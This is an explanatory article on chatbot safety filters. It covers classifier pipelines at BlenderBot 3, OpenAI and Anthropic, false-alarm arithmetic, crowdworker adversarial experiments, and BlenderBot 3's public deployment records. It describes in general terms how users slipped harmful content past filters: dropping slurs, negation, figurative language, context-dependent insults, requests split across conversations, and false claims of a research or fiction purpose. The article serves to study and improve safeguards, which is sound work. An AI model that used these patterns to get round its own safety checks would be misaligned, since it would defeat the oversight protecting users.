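# Safety filters for chatbots: how users get past them and what deployed systems have taught

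## How a chatbot's safety filter works and why it misses things

A chatbot is a program built around a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text how conversations tend to continue. Some of that text is abusive or dangerous, and the model can reproduce it. Companies that open a chatbot to the public therefore put a safety filter around the model, meaning any part of the system that blocks, replaces or reroutes a message because it looks unsafe. The core of a filter is usually a safety classifier, a second and often much smaller model that scores how likely a message or a whole conversation is to be unsafe. A bypass occurs when a user gets a reply that the filter is meant to stop. A deliberate bypass is also called a jailbreak.

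Safety filters now cover more kinds of harm than they once did. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because it was posting racist and sexist tweets. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a comparison of safety methods by Facebook's AI laboratory, still dealt mostly with offensive language. As of 2026, the same kinds of filter are also used to stop chatbots from helping with cyberattacks, biological weapons, violence and self-harm. Requests for such help are harder to identify, because a dangerous request can be polite and a harmless one can sound alarming.

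### The path of a message

BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022 for adults in the United States, has a simple safety filter. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe it as a set of checks that run on both the user's message and the bot's reply before it is sent.

When a user sends a message, a classifier uses the dialogue so far to label the new message safe or unsafe, and a keyword list catches words that often appear in inappropriate messages. If either one flags the message, the bot changes the subject instead of answering, to avoid a conversation it will handle badly. Separate checks look for signs that the user intends self-harm and for medical topics such as covid, and these have their own fixed replies. Both the fixed replies and the changes of subject are called canned responses.

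If the message passes, the language model writes a reply, sometimes after searching the internet or retrieving stored notes on the conversation. The same classifier and keyword list then check the draft. If the draft is flagged, the chatbot changes the subject instead of sending it. If an offensive reply still gets through, the user can press a thumbs-down button and say why.

The classifier was trained on three collections of labelled text: comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, messages that paid workers wrote to fool an earlier classifier, and conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke a bot. The change of subject comes from the earlier work by Xu and colleagues, whose system picked a topic at random from a list of 1,087 that they considered safe. This could produce odd replies, as in one test exchange where the user mocked old people and the bot suggested talking about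 the singer Gary Numan.

Filters in 2025 and 2026 keep this outline and add to every stage. Some additions act before the message arrives. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists three layers: training on examples of correct refusals, a fixed reminder of the safety policy at the start of each conversation in xAI's developer service, and filters on the input.

The input check has also expanded beyond the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers run on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models and cover everything the model takes in, including files, web search results, stored memory, and content from connected services. A user can therefore set off the filter with text that somebody else wrote.

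Checking this much text carefully takes time and computing power, so one approach is to put a fast filter in front of a slower one. OpenAI describes such a system in its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a freely available classifier that works through a written policy before it gives a label. The company runs a similar model of its own, and small, fast classifiers choose which content that model examines. In some cases the slower model runs alongside the conversation so that it doesn't delay the reply. However, the slower but better model may never check a message that the fast classifiers pass. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has since added classifiers that use a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it runs, as well as the text.

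A filter can also do more than deliver the reply or change the subject. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright. For many other requests, in cybersecurity and (on Opus 5.5) biology, its system runs the request again on a less capable model, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the model that gave it. The block can also come in the middle of a reply. OpenAI reroutes conversations too, but to give the user a better reply rather than to withhold a strong capability, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends conversations showing signs of acute distress to models better suited to answer them.

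OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes further checks that happen in the background, including hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material), blocklists, and review by trained staff, who read flagged conversations in context and can close accounts. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply a more sensitive filter to people who repeatedly break its rules. The filter can therefore block a sentence from one user that it would allow from another.

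### A separate filter or a safer model

BlenderBot 3 uses one network to write replies and another to check them for safety. The alternative, called baked-in safety, is to train the chatbot itself to give safe replies so that it depends less on a separate filter.

Xu and colleagues trained safety into the chatbot itself, using a classifier only during training. They ran the classifier over the chatbot's training conversations, and wherever it flagged the last message or the reply that followed, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. A model trained on the result learns to change the subject when a conversation becomes abusive, and no longer needs the classifier. Deleting the abusive conversations works less well, because people do abuse chatbots, and a model trained without examples of abuse may repeat it.

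They then compared the designs on 180 conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke a bot. Each system wrote the next reply, and three people judged whether it was acceptable. The unprotected model gave an acceptable reply 55% of the time. Baked-in safety raised this to 75.6% with one classifier and 78.3% with another. Using the same two classifiers as separate filters gave 87.2% and 83.9%. A classifier trained on provoked conversations reached 94.4%. With only 180 conversations, the six-point gap between 78.3% and 83.9% could be chance, though the twelve-point gap for the other classifier is hard to explain that way. The 94.4% calls for more caution because that classifier had trained on conversations from the same collection effort, and because the test conversations were fixed, so nobody could adapt to the new filter. Paid judges also compared pairs of finished chats and showed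 no clear preference for talking to these two-stage versions or the unprotected bot.

These results determined the design of BlenderBot 3. Its predecessor had used baked-in safety, but Shuster and colleagues switched to a separate classifier because their evaluations showed that this made the chatbot safer without making it less engaging.

Engineers can also improve a separate filter without retraining the chatbot. The filter is outside the conversation, so a user who manipulates the chatbot doesn't change the filter. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's Gemini models, recommends its content filters on these grounds and warns that determined attackers may still get past the model's own training. However, running two models costs more than running one, and anyone who downloads a publicly released model can leave out the filter, while safety training remains part of the model. A model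 that handles risk itself also has subtler options than blocking. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes OpenAI's version, called safe completions, in which the model learns to give a partial or general answer where the full detail could do harm.

The large providers now use both safety training and safeguards outside the model, which Google (2026) calls "out-of-model mitigations". The model's own safeguards have also become more adjustable since 2020. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as high-risk.

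A filter adds protection to a model's own refusals, but less than its overall catch rate suggests, because it is more likely to miss the unsafe requests that the model answers. If the model's training stops 90% of unsafe requests and the filter stops 90%, then 1% get past both when their failures are unrelated. If the filter stops 90% overall but only 80% of those the model answers, 2% get past both. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares how often separate classifiers catch the requests that a model refuses with how often they catch the ones it answers. With each classifier set to flag 1% of harmless messages, gpt-oss-safeguard caught refused requests 1.1 times as often as answered ones, and another classifier, WildGuard, caught them 1.4 times as often. The ratio stayed above one at looser and tighter settings for all seven classifiers in the comparison,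 except in two cases where a classifier caught none of the answered requests.

### Thresholds and rare events

A classifier gives each message a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the filter blocks a message. The lower the threshold, the more the filter blocks. At any threshold, the filter lets some unsafe messages through (misses, or false negatives) and blocks some harmless ones (over-blocking, or false positives).

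Google Cloud lets its customers choose whether to block each category of harm at low, medium or high levels of probability or severity. Xu and colleagues set thresholds by hand for a classifier that detected sensitive topics such as politics and medicine. After trying several values, they settled on 0.55 for most topics and 0.7 for sexual content, to catch enough sensitive talk without interrupting too many ordinary conversations. The topic classifier still triggered about three times as often as their safety classifier. When it was used alone, judges preferred the unfiltered bot by 63 to 37.

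When unsafe messages are rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages (0.1%) are unsafe, and the filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It blocks 950 unsafe messages and misses 50, but it also blocks 9,990 harmless ones. About 91% of the 10,940 blocked messages are therefore harmless.

In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are unsafe, *c* the share of unsafe messages that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then the share of blocks that are correct is

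*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When very few messages are unsafe (*p* is tiny), the share of blocks that are correct depends mainly on *f*, the rate at which the filter flags harmless messages. For half the blocks in the example to be correct, the filter would have to flag fewer than one harmless message in a thousand while still catching 95% of unsafe ones.

The table adds a looser and a stricter threshold, with invented but plausible rates.

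| Threshold | Unsafe messages stopped | Unsafe messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 800 | 200 | 999 | 56% |
| As in the example (95%, 1%) | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Stricter (99%, 5%) | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 98% |

Moving from the loose setting to the middle one stops 150 more unsafe messages but blocks about 60 more harmless messages for each one stopped. The next step stops another 40 unsafe messages and blocks 999 more harmless ones for each. Whether a stricter setting is worthwhile depends on what a missed unsafe message can lead to and what a block does to the user. At the middle setting, a person who sends twenty harmless messages a day would have one blocked about every five days. That is tolerable if the user is switched to a slightly weaker model, but much less so if their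 account is closed.

A filter's accuracy means little unless one knows how common unsafe messages are in its traffic, and estimates of that depend on what is counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares this to medical screening, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a much higher figure, about 8% malicious queries, taken from public collections of chatbot conversations. It still finds that, for a detector that catches nine in ten malicious queries and wrongly flags one in ten harmless ones, only 44% of flagged queries would be malicious. At 8%, the filter in the worked example would do far better,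 with about 89% of its blocks correct.

A classifier's false-alarm rate depends on the traffic, so a developer who measures 1% on one set of messages can't safely promise 1% on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* set each classifier to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from one public collection. At the same thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from a second collection, because people in that collection wrote about different things in different ways.

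Filters differ in how they balance false alarms against missed harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares four purpose-built classifiers with general language models used for the same task. The purpose-built classifiers raised fewer false alarms, while the general models wrongly flagged about a third of harmless items on average. But two of the purpose-built classifiers missed many harmful items: Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Some of these items fell outside what their makers say the classifiers cover, so the figures illustrate the risk of using a filter outside its intended scope more than they measure its general miss rate.

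Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a strict filter at the model's launch that blocked almost all biology questions, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it on new data made from them, which cut fallbacks on biology by about 85%. Loosening the threshold would have let more harmful requests through along with the harmless ones. A better classifier separates the two more cleanly, so it can make fewer errors of both kinds. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research requests, but doesn't give a miss rate.

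### Why unsafe messages get through

The simplest reason a filter misses something is that its classifier underestimates how severe the content is. OpenAI found that this explained most of the content that slipped past its blocks, and began adjusting its thresholds in response. Adjusting thresholds works when unsafe messages score somewhat higher than harmless ones. Many bypasses succeed because the unsafe message doesn't score higher, and the causes differ enough that fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

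The oldest weakness of safety filters is that they miss harm expressed in harmless words. Xu and colleagues barred a chatbot from using any word on a list of offensive terms. The listed words disappeared from its replies, but a classifier still flagged 9.1% of the replies as unsafe with one list and 7.9% with another, compared with 10.0% before. The chatbot was producing much the same content in other words. Classifiers do better than lists because they respond to combinations of words, but they also rely on vocabulary. *Safety-Flag* includes a sentence that proposes excluding disabled children from public schools without using a slur. Two models flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B, a general model with a low false-alarm rate, did not.

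Some harm can't be seen in any single message. An answer of "yes" is safe or unsafe depending on the question, and a filter that reads one message at a time can't tell which. BlenderBot 3's classifier therefore reads the dialogue. In the work behind it, the gain from doing so was modest. On provoked conversations, a classifier given the whole exchange scored 80.8 on a 100-point measure that combines misses and false alarms, compared with 78.3 for one given only the latest message. Those tests covered offensive language, which often shows in a single line. Context matters more in conversations about suicide or violence. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary until you read them alongside earlier signs of distress. After training ChatGPT to make that connection, OpenAI measured a 50% improvement in safe responses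 in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a 16% improvement in those about harming others. It did not publish the rates before and after, so how often responses are still unsafe is unknown.

Even a filter that reads the whole conversation can miss a harmful purpose that someone splits across several conversations. Each part can be a question that thousands of people ask for good reasons, so no single message or conversation is unsafe. To block the parts, the filter would have to refuse a common kind of question to everyone, and by the arithmetic above, that would mean refusing a great many people with good reasons to ask. The alternative is to carry information over from earlier conversations. OpenAI has ChatGPT keep safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. It stores them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern.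 So far they cover self-harm and harm to others. The notes help only if something in an earlier conversation looked worrying enough to write down, and keeping more of them would mean keeping more records about people who have done nothing wrong.

The danger of some requests depends on who is asking. A user may say that a question is for a novel, a history lesson or a laboratory, and often this is true. The filter has little besides the text to go on, so a novelist and an attacker who send the same words get the same score. Neither a different threshold nor more training on the text alone can separate them. Biology has many such cases. As Anthropic points out, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. People with bad intentions can present their work as research of this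 kind. Providers therefore look for evidence outside the conversation. Anthropic verifies security and life-science organisations and gives them less restricted access, and OpenAI's human reviewers look at patterns of behaviour over time. Both methods reach only a small share of users. For everyone else, the provider must either believe the stated purpose or refuse some people who told the truth.

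A classifier also fails on unfamiliar forms of text, because it learns from examples and its scores become unreliable on writing unlike them, such as another language, odd spelling, new slang, or a disguised or encoded message. This difference between the training data and the messages a filter meets in use is called distribution shift. Xu and colleagues measured a mild case, in which the subject and language stayed the same. Their classifier scored 90.7 on ordinary offensive messages like those in its training data, but 61.0 on conversations in which people were provoking a bot. Adding such conversations to the training data raised the score to about 80. All their annotators were English speakers in the United States, so the classifier also learned a local standard for what counts as an insult.

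Even recent models can perform much worse in some languages than in others. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, at its most thorough setting, answered 81.9% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test in Spanish and 52.6% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that this test does not measure how well the model classifies unsafe text, but a model that understands a language poorly is probably also worse at judging harm in it.

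The last cause is in the chatbot itself, not the filter around it. Developers train a chatbot both to help and to refuse, and some requests fit both lessons. The experiments with baked-in safety show this conflict. Xu and colleagues varied how often a model trained on examples of changing the subject. At one setting, it changed the subject in 29% of replies to rough internet discussions, and a classifier flagged 3.3% of its replies. At three times that weight, the figures were 66% and 0.9%. A smaller model that learned the habit from the start of its training changed the subject far too often, even in friendly chat. A chatbot has no firm rule for choosing between helping and refusing, so wording that strengthens the habit of helping can make it answer when it should refuse. A long conversation may do the same without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that ChatGPT might correctly point to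 a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

Better training narrows this gap. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers around the model have to catch the requests it doesn't refuse. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that existing filters can often block most known jailbreaks, so tests on a model without filters exaggerate how well the attacks would work against a complete system. This finding applies mainly to attacks that weren't designed to get past a filter. An attacker who targets the filter itself and can see which attempts it blocks is harder to stop.

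## Experiments with paid adversaries

For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory hired crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for a fee, to write offensive messages that a safety classifier would label safe. They retrained the classifier on the messages it had missed, then had workers attack the new version. The method came from computer security, where one team writes a program, another looks for its weaknesses, and the first repairs them.

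### Attacking the classifier

The original classifier had learned from Wikipedia discussion comments, and on fresh comments of that kind it scored 83.3 out of 100. The score, called F1, combines precision *P*, the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, with recall *R*, the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags:

F1 = 100 × 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A high score needs both. If one message in ten is offensive, a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall but scores only 18.

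Workers played for five points at a time. For each point they had two tries to write a message that the classifier marked as safe but that nobody should send in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. They saw the classifier's verdict after each try. The points had no cash value. Each round yielded 1,000 successful messages, and from the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. For comparison, the researchers collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who did not have to fool a classifier.

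The workers averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of messages that got through fell from 74% in the first round to 31% in the second and 18% in the third. The need to fool two classifiers explains almost none of the drop, because fewer than 1% of messages got past the newer classifier but not the original.

Workers trying to beat a classifier mostly avoided swearing. A list of obscenities matched 18.2% of the messages in the comparison set, 2.6% of those from the first round and 1.2% of those from the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the comparison messages and 9.8% of the third round's. Reviewers who didn't know each message's source also compared 100 first-round attacks with 100 comparison messages. The attacks relied more often on negation (23 against 12), on figurative language such as "snakes hiding in the grass" (19 against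 11), and on knowledge of the world (14 against 8), such as the fact that many cultures consider eating cats offensive. With samples this small, some of these differences could be due to chance, but the fall in swearing from 13 messages to none almost certainly isn't. The targets also changed, with bullying falling from 60 messages to 28 and abuse of protected groups rising from 16 to 25. A dataset collected this way contains messages that one classifier missed, which can differ a good deal from what abusive people usually write.

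The table gives each version's F1 on messages held back from training. A score is zero by design where the workers kept only messages that version missed.

| Test messages | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Trained on the comparison set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacks | 0 (by design) | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 (by design) | 0 (by design) | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
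| Round 3 attacks | 0 (by design) | 32.1 | 0 (by design) | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |

The last column shows the control, a classifier given as many new examples as the one retrained three times. It scored only 13.7 on the third round's attacks, while the retrained classifier scored 59.9. The gain therefore came from having workers try to fool a classifier, not from the amount of data.

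Even 59.9 is a modest score, since it means catching 50 of the 100 offensive test messages. Retraining seems to have created some new weaknesses while removing old ones. The first-round classifier caught 22 of the 100 third-round test messages, all of which its successor had missed. Retraining also led to more false alarms on ordinary text. On Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 82% to 86% between the original classifier and the last, but precision fell from 85% to 71%, so the share of flags that were mistakes roughly doubled, from 15% to 29%.

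For a fourth round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a friendly chat and asked for an offensive next line that would get past the classifier retrained three times. The average score went back up to 2.89. (Their count by message puts the share that got through at 77%, which is hard to reconcile with that average but is also far above the third round's share.) Workers could now write a sentence that was insulting only because of what came before it. In one chat, a person mentions working at a gas station, and the other replies that they need to follow their dream of not working in one. After retraining on 2,400 such replies, a classifier that read the whole exchange scored 66.4 and one that read only the last line scored 59.0.

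Newly written attacks defeat filters that do well on familiar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares 1,300 prompts from public collections with 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best classifier on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% correct to 33.8% on the new ones. The new prompts were harder because they wrapped the harmful request in a context, while the public ones stated it openly. The drop therefore reflects both unfamiliar wording and better disguise.

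### Attacking the chatbot

In the 2019 experiment, people wrote all the offensive text. The following year, Xu and colleagues had workers attack the chatbot instead of the classifier. Each worker spoke first in a 14-turn conversation and tried to provoke the bot into an unsafe reply while keeping the conversation natural. After each reply, the worker estimated how many people would find it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels.

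The resulting collection, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. Since the two sides took turns, roughly a quarter of the bots' replies and half of the workers' messages were offensive. In about a fifth of the conversations, the worker never got an offensive reply.

Workers who attack a chatbot produce different data from those who attack a classifier, because they do not have to write something offensive that looks harmless. They can be openly abusive or polite, since only the chatbot's reply counts. When a worker wrote that women belong in the home, the unprotected bot agreed. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, it replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there. The 2019 data contains no failures like these because no chatbot took part. About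 a third of offensive messages drew an offensive reply from the bot, compared with 12.9% of harmless ones.

This is why a classifier trained on the 2019 attacks did so poorly on provoked conversations. Adding such conversations to a large classifier's training data raised its score on them by 20 points and lowered its score on the 2019 attacks by only two, from 85.9 to 83.9.

The workers also got better with practice. Other things being equal, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each additional message in a conversation, which suggests that people were working out the weaknesses of the bot they faced. Workers who went on to accept more tasks had already done better than others on their first. Long conversations and repeat workers make such a collection cheaper to build, but they also fill it with attacks by unusually persistent and skilful people.

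The workers' instructions also affected the results. Many workers began by swearing, which existing classifiers already caught, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. The workers' own messages became less offensive, and the odds that a worker marked a reply as unsafe about doubled. When independent raters judged the replies, the odds rose by only about 20%, so attackers who score their own success may exaggerate it. Independent raters are also an imperfect standard. In a related labelling task, their agreement on whether a message was offensive was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

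*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that a published attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, can be high because the requests were never really harmful. In one evaluation it cites, requests about political activities had the highest success rate, above 80%, but the paper disputes that answering them would have been a failure.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested the influence of instructions more systematically, using language models as the attackers. Red teaming means attacking a system on its developer's behalf to find its failures. They took five real sets of instructions, including one from Meta, and rewrote each to name one of three harms at three levels of detail. This gave 45 versions and 22,500 attacks on five models. Very general and very specific descriptions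 of the harm both produced more successes than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples were associated with more successes, and instructions that defined the harm with fewer. The results on detail are firmer because the researchers varied the level of detail deliberately. Examples and definitions came with the original texts, and five texts are too few to separate their effects from those of other differences between the texts. It is unclear how far these results apply to human attackers, though the change that Xu and colleagues saw after rewriting their instructions is consistent with these results.

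### Safety scores and engagement

The safety scores that led Meta to prefer a separate filter for BlenderBot 3 come from 180 of these provoked conversations, 30 with each of six bots.

A safety score on such a test means little without a measure of conversation quality, because a bot can do well without understanding anything. A suggestion to talk about something else is hardly ever offensive, so a bot that answered every message that way would score nearly 100%. One small model with baked-in safety came close to doing this. A classifier flagged 0.05% of its replies to rough internet discussions, compared with 15.9% for the same model without safety training. But because it kept changing the subject, the overlap between its words and a real person's reply in friendly chat fell by about half, from 0.153 to 0.072.

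Xu and colleagues had judges read ordinary conversations with two bots and choose which one they would rather talk to for a long time. The table shows their choices alongside the safety scores. A preference of 50% means the judges were evenly split between that version and the unprotected bot.

| Version of the chatbot | Acceptable replies when provoked | Judges who preferred it to the unprotected bot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
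|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 55.0% | – | – |
| Separate classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Separate classifier trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Sensitive-topic filter alone | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Baked-in safety, added in later training | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Baked-in safety from the start | 68.3% | 45% | 0.0% |

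The bot with baked-in safety shows how much a safety score depends on the test. When given rough internet discussions, it changed the subject 97.2% of the time and a classifier flagged almost none of its replies, but it failed nearly a third of the time in the provoked conversations. It had probably learned to recognise the style of hostile internet threads, which differs from how workers write when they try to goad a bot while keeping the conversation natural.

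The table omits data cleaning, which removes offensive text before training, because the researchers tried it only on small models and scored the results automatically. Dropping every author whose posts the classifier flagged more than 12% of the time cut flagged replies from 15.9% to 11.1%, but left only 30% of the training data. Removing individual exchanges instead kept 70% of the data and cut flagged replies to 5.8%, apparently because much of the offensive language came from people who were usually civil. Neither method made the replies less humanlike. After further training on polite conversations, the classifier flagged about 6 to 7% of replies from both cleaned models. It flagged only 0.2% from a baked-in model trained with enough extra examples of changing the subject, and that model's replies overlapped with human replies about as much.

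Nobody provoked these small models, so it is uncertain how well cleaning the training data works under attack. One hint comes from DialoGPT, a different chatbot whose developers had excluded offensive forums from its training data. It gave acceptable replies in 52.8% or 61.7% of the provoked conversations, depending on a setting for reply length, which is no real improvement on the unprotected bot's 55%.

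Xu and colleagues' figures support the claim that a filter which seldom interrupts has no large effect on how much people like ordinary conversations. This is weaker than their conclusion that a chatbot can be both safe and engaging. Of the versions in the table, only the one with just the topic filter lost by a statistically significant margin. The paper doesn't report how many judgements each comparison used, but a 40–60 split was significant and a 45–55 split was not. If the comparisons were of similar size, each had between about 100 and 400 judgements and could have missed a real loss of five points.

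The results for the topic filter are also hard to reconcile. It interrupted 8.0% of replies both alone and combined with the separate classifier, yet the judges split evenly on the combined version. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, though chance is a plausible reason.

The larger problem is that the two tests used different conversations. The safety test used conversations in which people provoked the chatbot, while the engagement test used ordinary ones, in which the best filter changed the subject only three times in a thousand replies. The engagement judges therefore rarely saw a filter change the subject. Someone who wants to talk about politics or an illness would trigger the filter far more often, and the topic filter's poor result suggests that they would dislike it.

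The bot's replacement for a blocked reply may also matter. A version with baked-in safety that gave a fixed apology lost 40 to 60, while one that changed the subject lost 46 to 54, a difference that is not significant. The direction makes sense because a new topic, unlike an apology, gives the user something to answer.

### From paid attackers to real users

The main advantage of these experiments is that researchers control what changes. Xu and colleagues put different protections around the same chatbot and gave every version the same conversations, so any difference in scores too large to be chance comes from the protection. Dinan and colleagues likewise held the model and the amount of data constant. Researchers can rarely isolate causes this way from records of a public chatbot, because the users, the model and the filter all change together.

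The drawback of fixed conversations is that nobody could adapt their attacks to Xu and colleagues' best classifier. The live attacks of 2019 had shown how quickly people find new weaknesses after a classifier improves.

The experiments also can't show how common attacks are, because the researchers paid people to attack. Workers sent at least one offensive message in 84% of the provoked conversations. Earlier studies cited by Xu and colleagues suggest that users abuse the bot in about one conversation in ten. Dinan and colleagues also chose the share of offensive messages in their test, setting it at one in ten, which makes a filter's precision look better than it would if such messages were rarer. On third-round attacks, their final classifier caught 50 of 100 offensive messages and wrongly flagged 17 of 900 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of its flags were correct. If only one message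 in a thousand were offensive, the same error rates would make fewer than 3% of its flags correct.

These experiments also cannot show what real users send. Researchers later compared both datasets with conversations from a public chatbot. A pilot by the US standards agency NIST (2025) compared attackers with ordinary users more directly, by giving both the same applications. It asked red teamers to make a television guide reveal plot endings, a meal planner suggest forbidden ingredients and a travel assistant invent facts, while other testers used the applications as intended. On a 10-point scale for broken rules, where higher is worse, the red teamers' sessions scored 5.40 for television, compared with 3.26 for ordinary use. The scores were 4.24 and 2.50 for meals, and 3.87 and 3.42 for travel.

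Attackers therefore exposed more failures, but ordinary use also produced many. For the television guide, the overall score, which includes the testers' own impressions, was worse for ordinary use (4.29) than for the attacks (3.55). The two groups answered different questionnaires, which may explain this reversal. Each task had only one application, and the ordinary testers were recruits following instructions, so they only roughly represent the public.

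*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compares users of general chatbots with participants in hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, using real conversations drawn from collections totalling 2.2 million. On measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability, successful jailbreaks hardly differed from normal conversations, and the two populations hardly differed from each other. This might mean that real attackers rarely need anything elaborate, but the result applies to abusive language and can't be extended to dangerous requests. The study counted a jailbreak whenever an automatic scorer found both the user's message and the reply toxic. That rule

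counts a user and a chatbot swearing at each other as a jailbreak, and it may count a polite request that obtains weapon-making instructions as normal.

The clearest comparison of adversarial tests with real use is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways to forecast a new model's behaviour in public. The first used OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, taken from real use because they had made earlier models misbehave. The second used a random sample of recent conversations, in which the new model wrote the next reply. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The challenging prompts predicted it 54% of the time, about as well as a coin toss. The comparison rests on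 few cases, since the challenging prompts cover only some categories (nine for GPT-5.4). These prompts also came from earlier failures rather than paid attackers, but the result is still relevant here because they too were selected for being difficult.

Williams and colleagues point out that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a random sample of one million. Someone has to look for it deliberately to find it before the public does, and companies now hire professional red teams as well as crowdworkers to do this.

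## Records of public deployments

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 to avoid two limits of paid testing. Shuster and colleagues argued that hiring crowdworkers costs too much at large scale, and that workers talk about whatever their instructions steer them towards. Organic users, who come to a chatbot by choice, pick their own subjects, invent their own attacks and come in much larger numbers. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from BlenderBot 3's first 15 weeks online, almost 40 times as many as paid workers had produced for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

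However, nobody pays organic users to be careful. Many give no feedback, and some try to make the chatbot misbehave, as users did with Tay. A public release also exposes people to the failures it is meant to uncover. Xu and colleagues defend the release, arguing that commercial chatbots were also failing in public and that outside researchers had no access to the records of the companies running them.

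### The BlenderBot 3 website

Visitors to the site first saw a page about the research, then terms and conditions they had to accept before chatting. The terms told users not to enter names, addresses or other personal information, and allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research. A box on the chat page, ticked by default, shared the conversation, and users had to untick it if they didn't want Meta to record the chat. A banner warned throughout that the model had problems and noted that feedback could help fix them.

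Users could rate each of the bot's messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those who pressed thumbs-down chose one of five reasons: the message was off topic or ignored them, was nonsensical or incorrect, was rude or inappropriate, looked like spam or advertising, or was wrong in some other way. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users could also click on a message to see how the bot had produced it, including what it had searched for and which document it had used.

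Meta published the conversations in 2023, as it had promised the year before, after running software to remove identifying details. The release has about 5.9 million messages and 154,000 pieces of user feedback, plus crowdworkers' ratings of about 23,000 messages. In the part that Xu and colleagues analysed, 31% of users gave feedback at least once, but users rated fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages and marked only 0.1% as inappropriate. The researchers therefore had three crowdworkers judge each message in a separate sample and used the majority judgment.

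### How the users and the bot behaved

The crowdworkers judged 10.3% of the users' messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1% of the bot's. Xu and colleagues then sorted the conversations into standard ones and adversarial ones, in which people tested the bot's limits or abused it. In standard conversations, 4.8% of the users' messages and 0.59% of the bot's were inappropriate. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 23.0% and 2.4%.

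The paper puts about 30% of users in the adversarial group, but it counts conversations rather than people. The group has 60,128 conversations, which make up 26% of the total and contain 29% of the users' messages. One person can have many conversations, so the share of people could be higher or lower.

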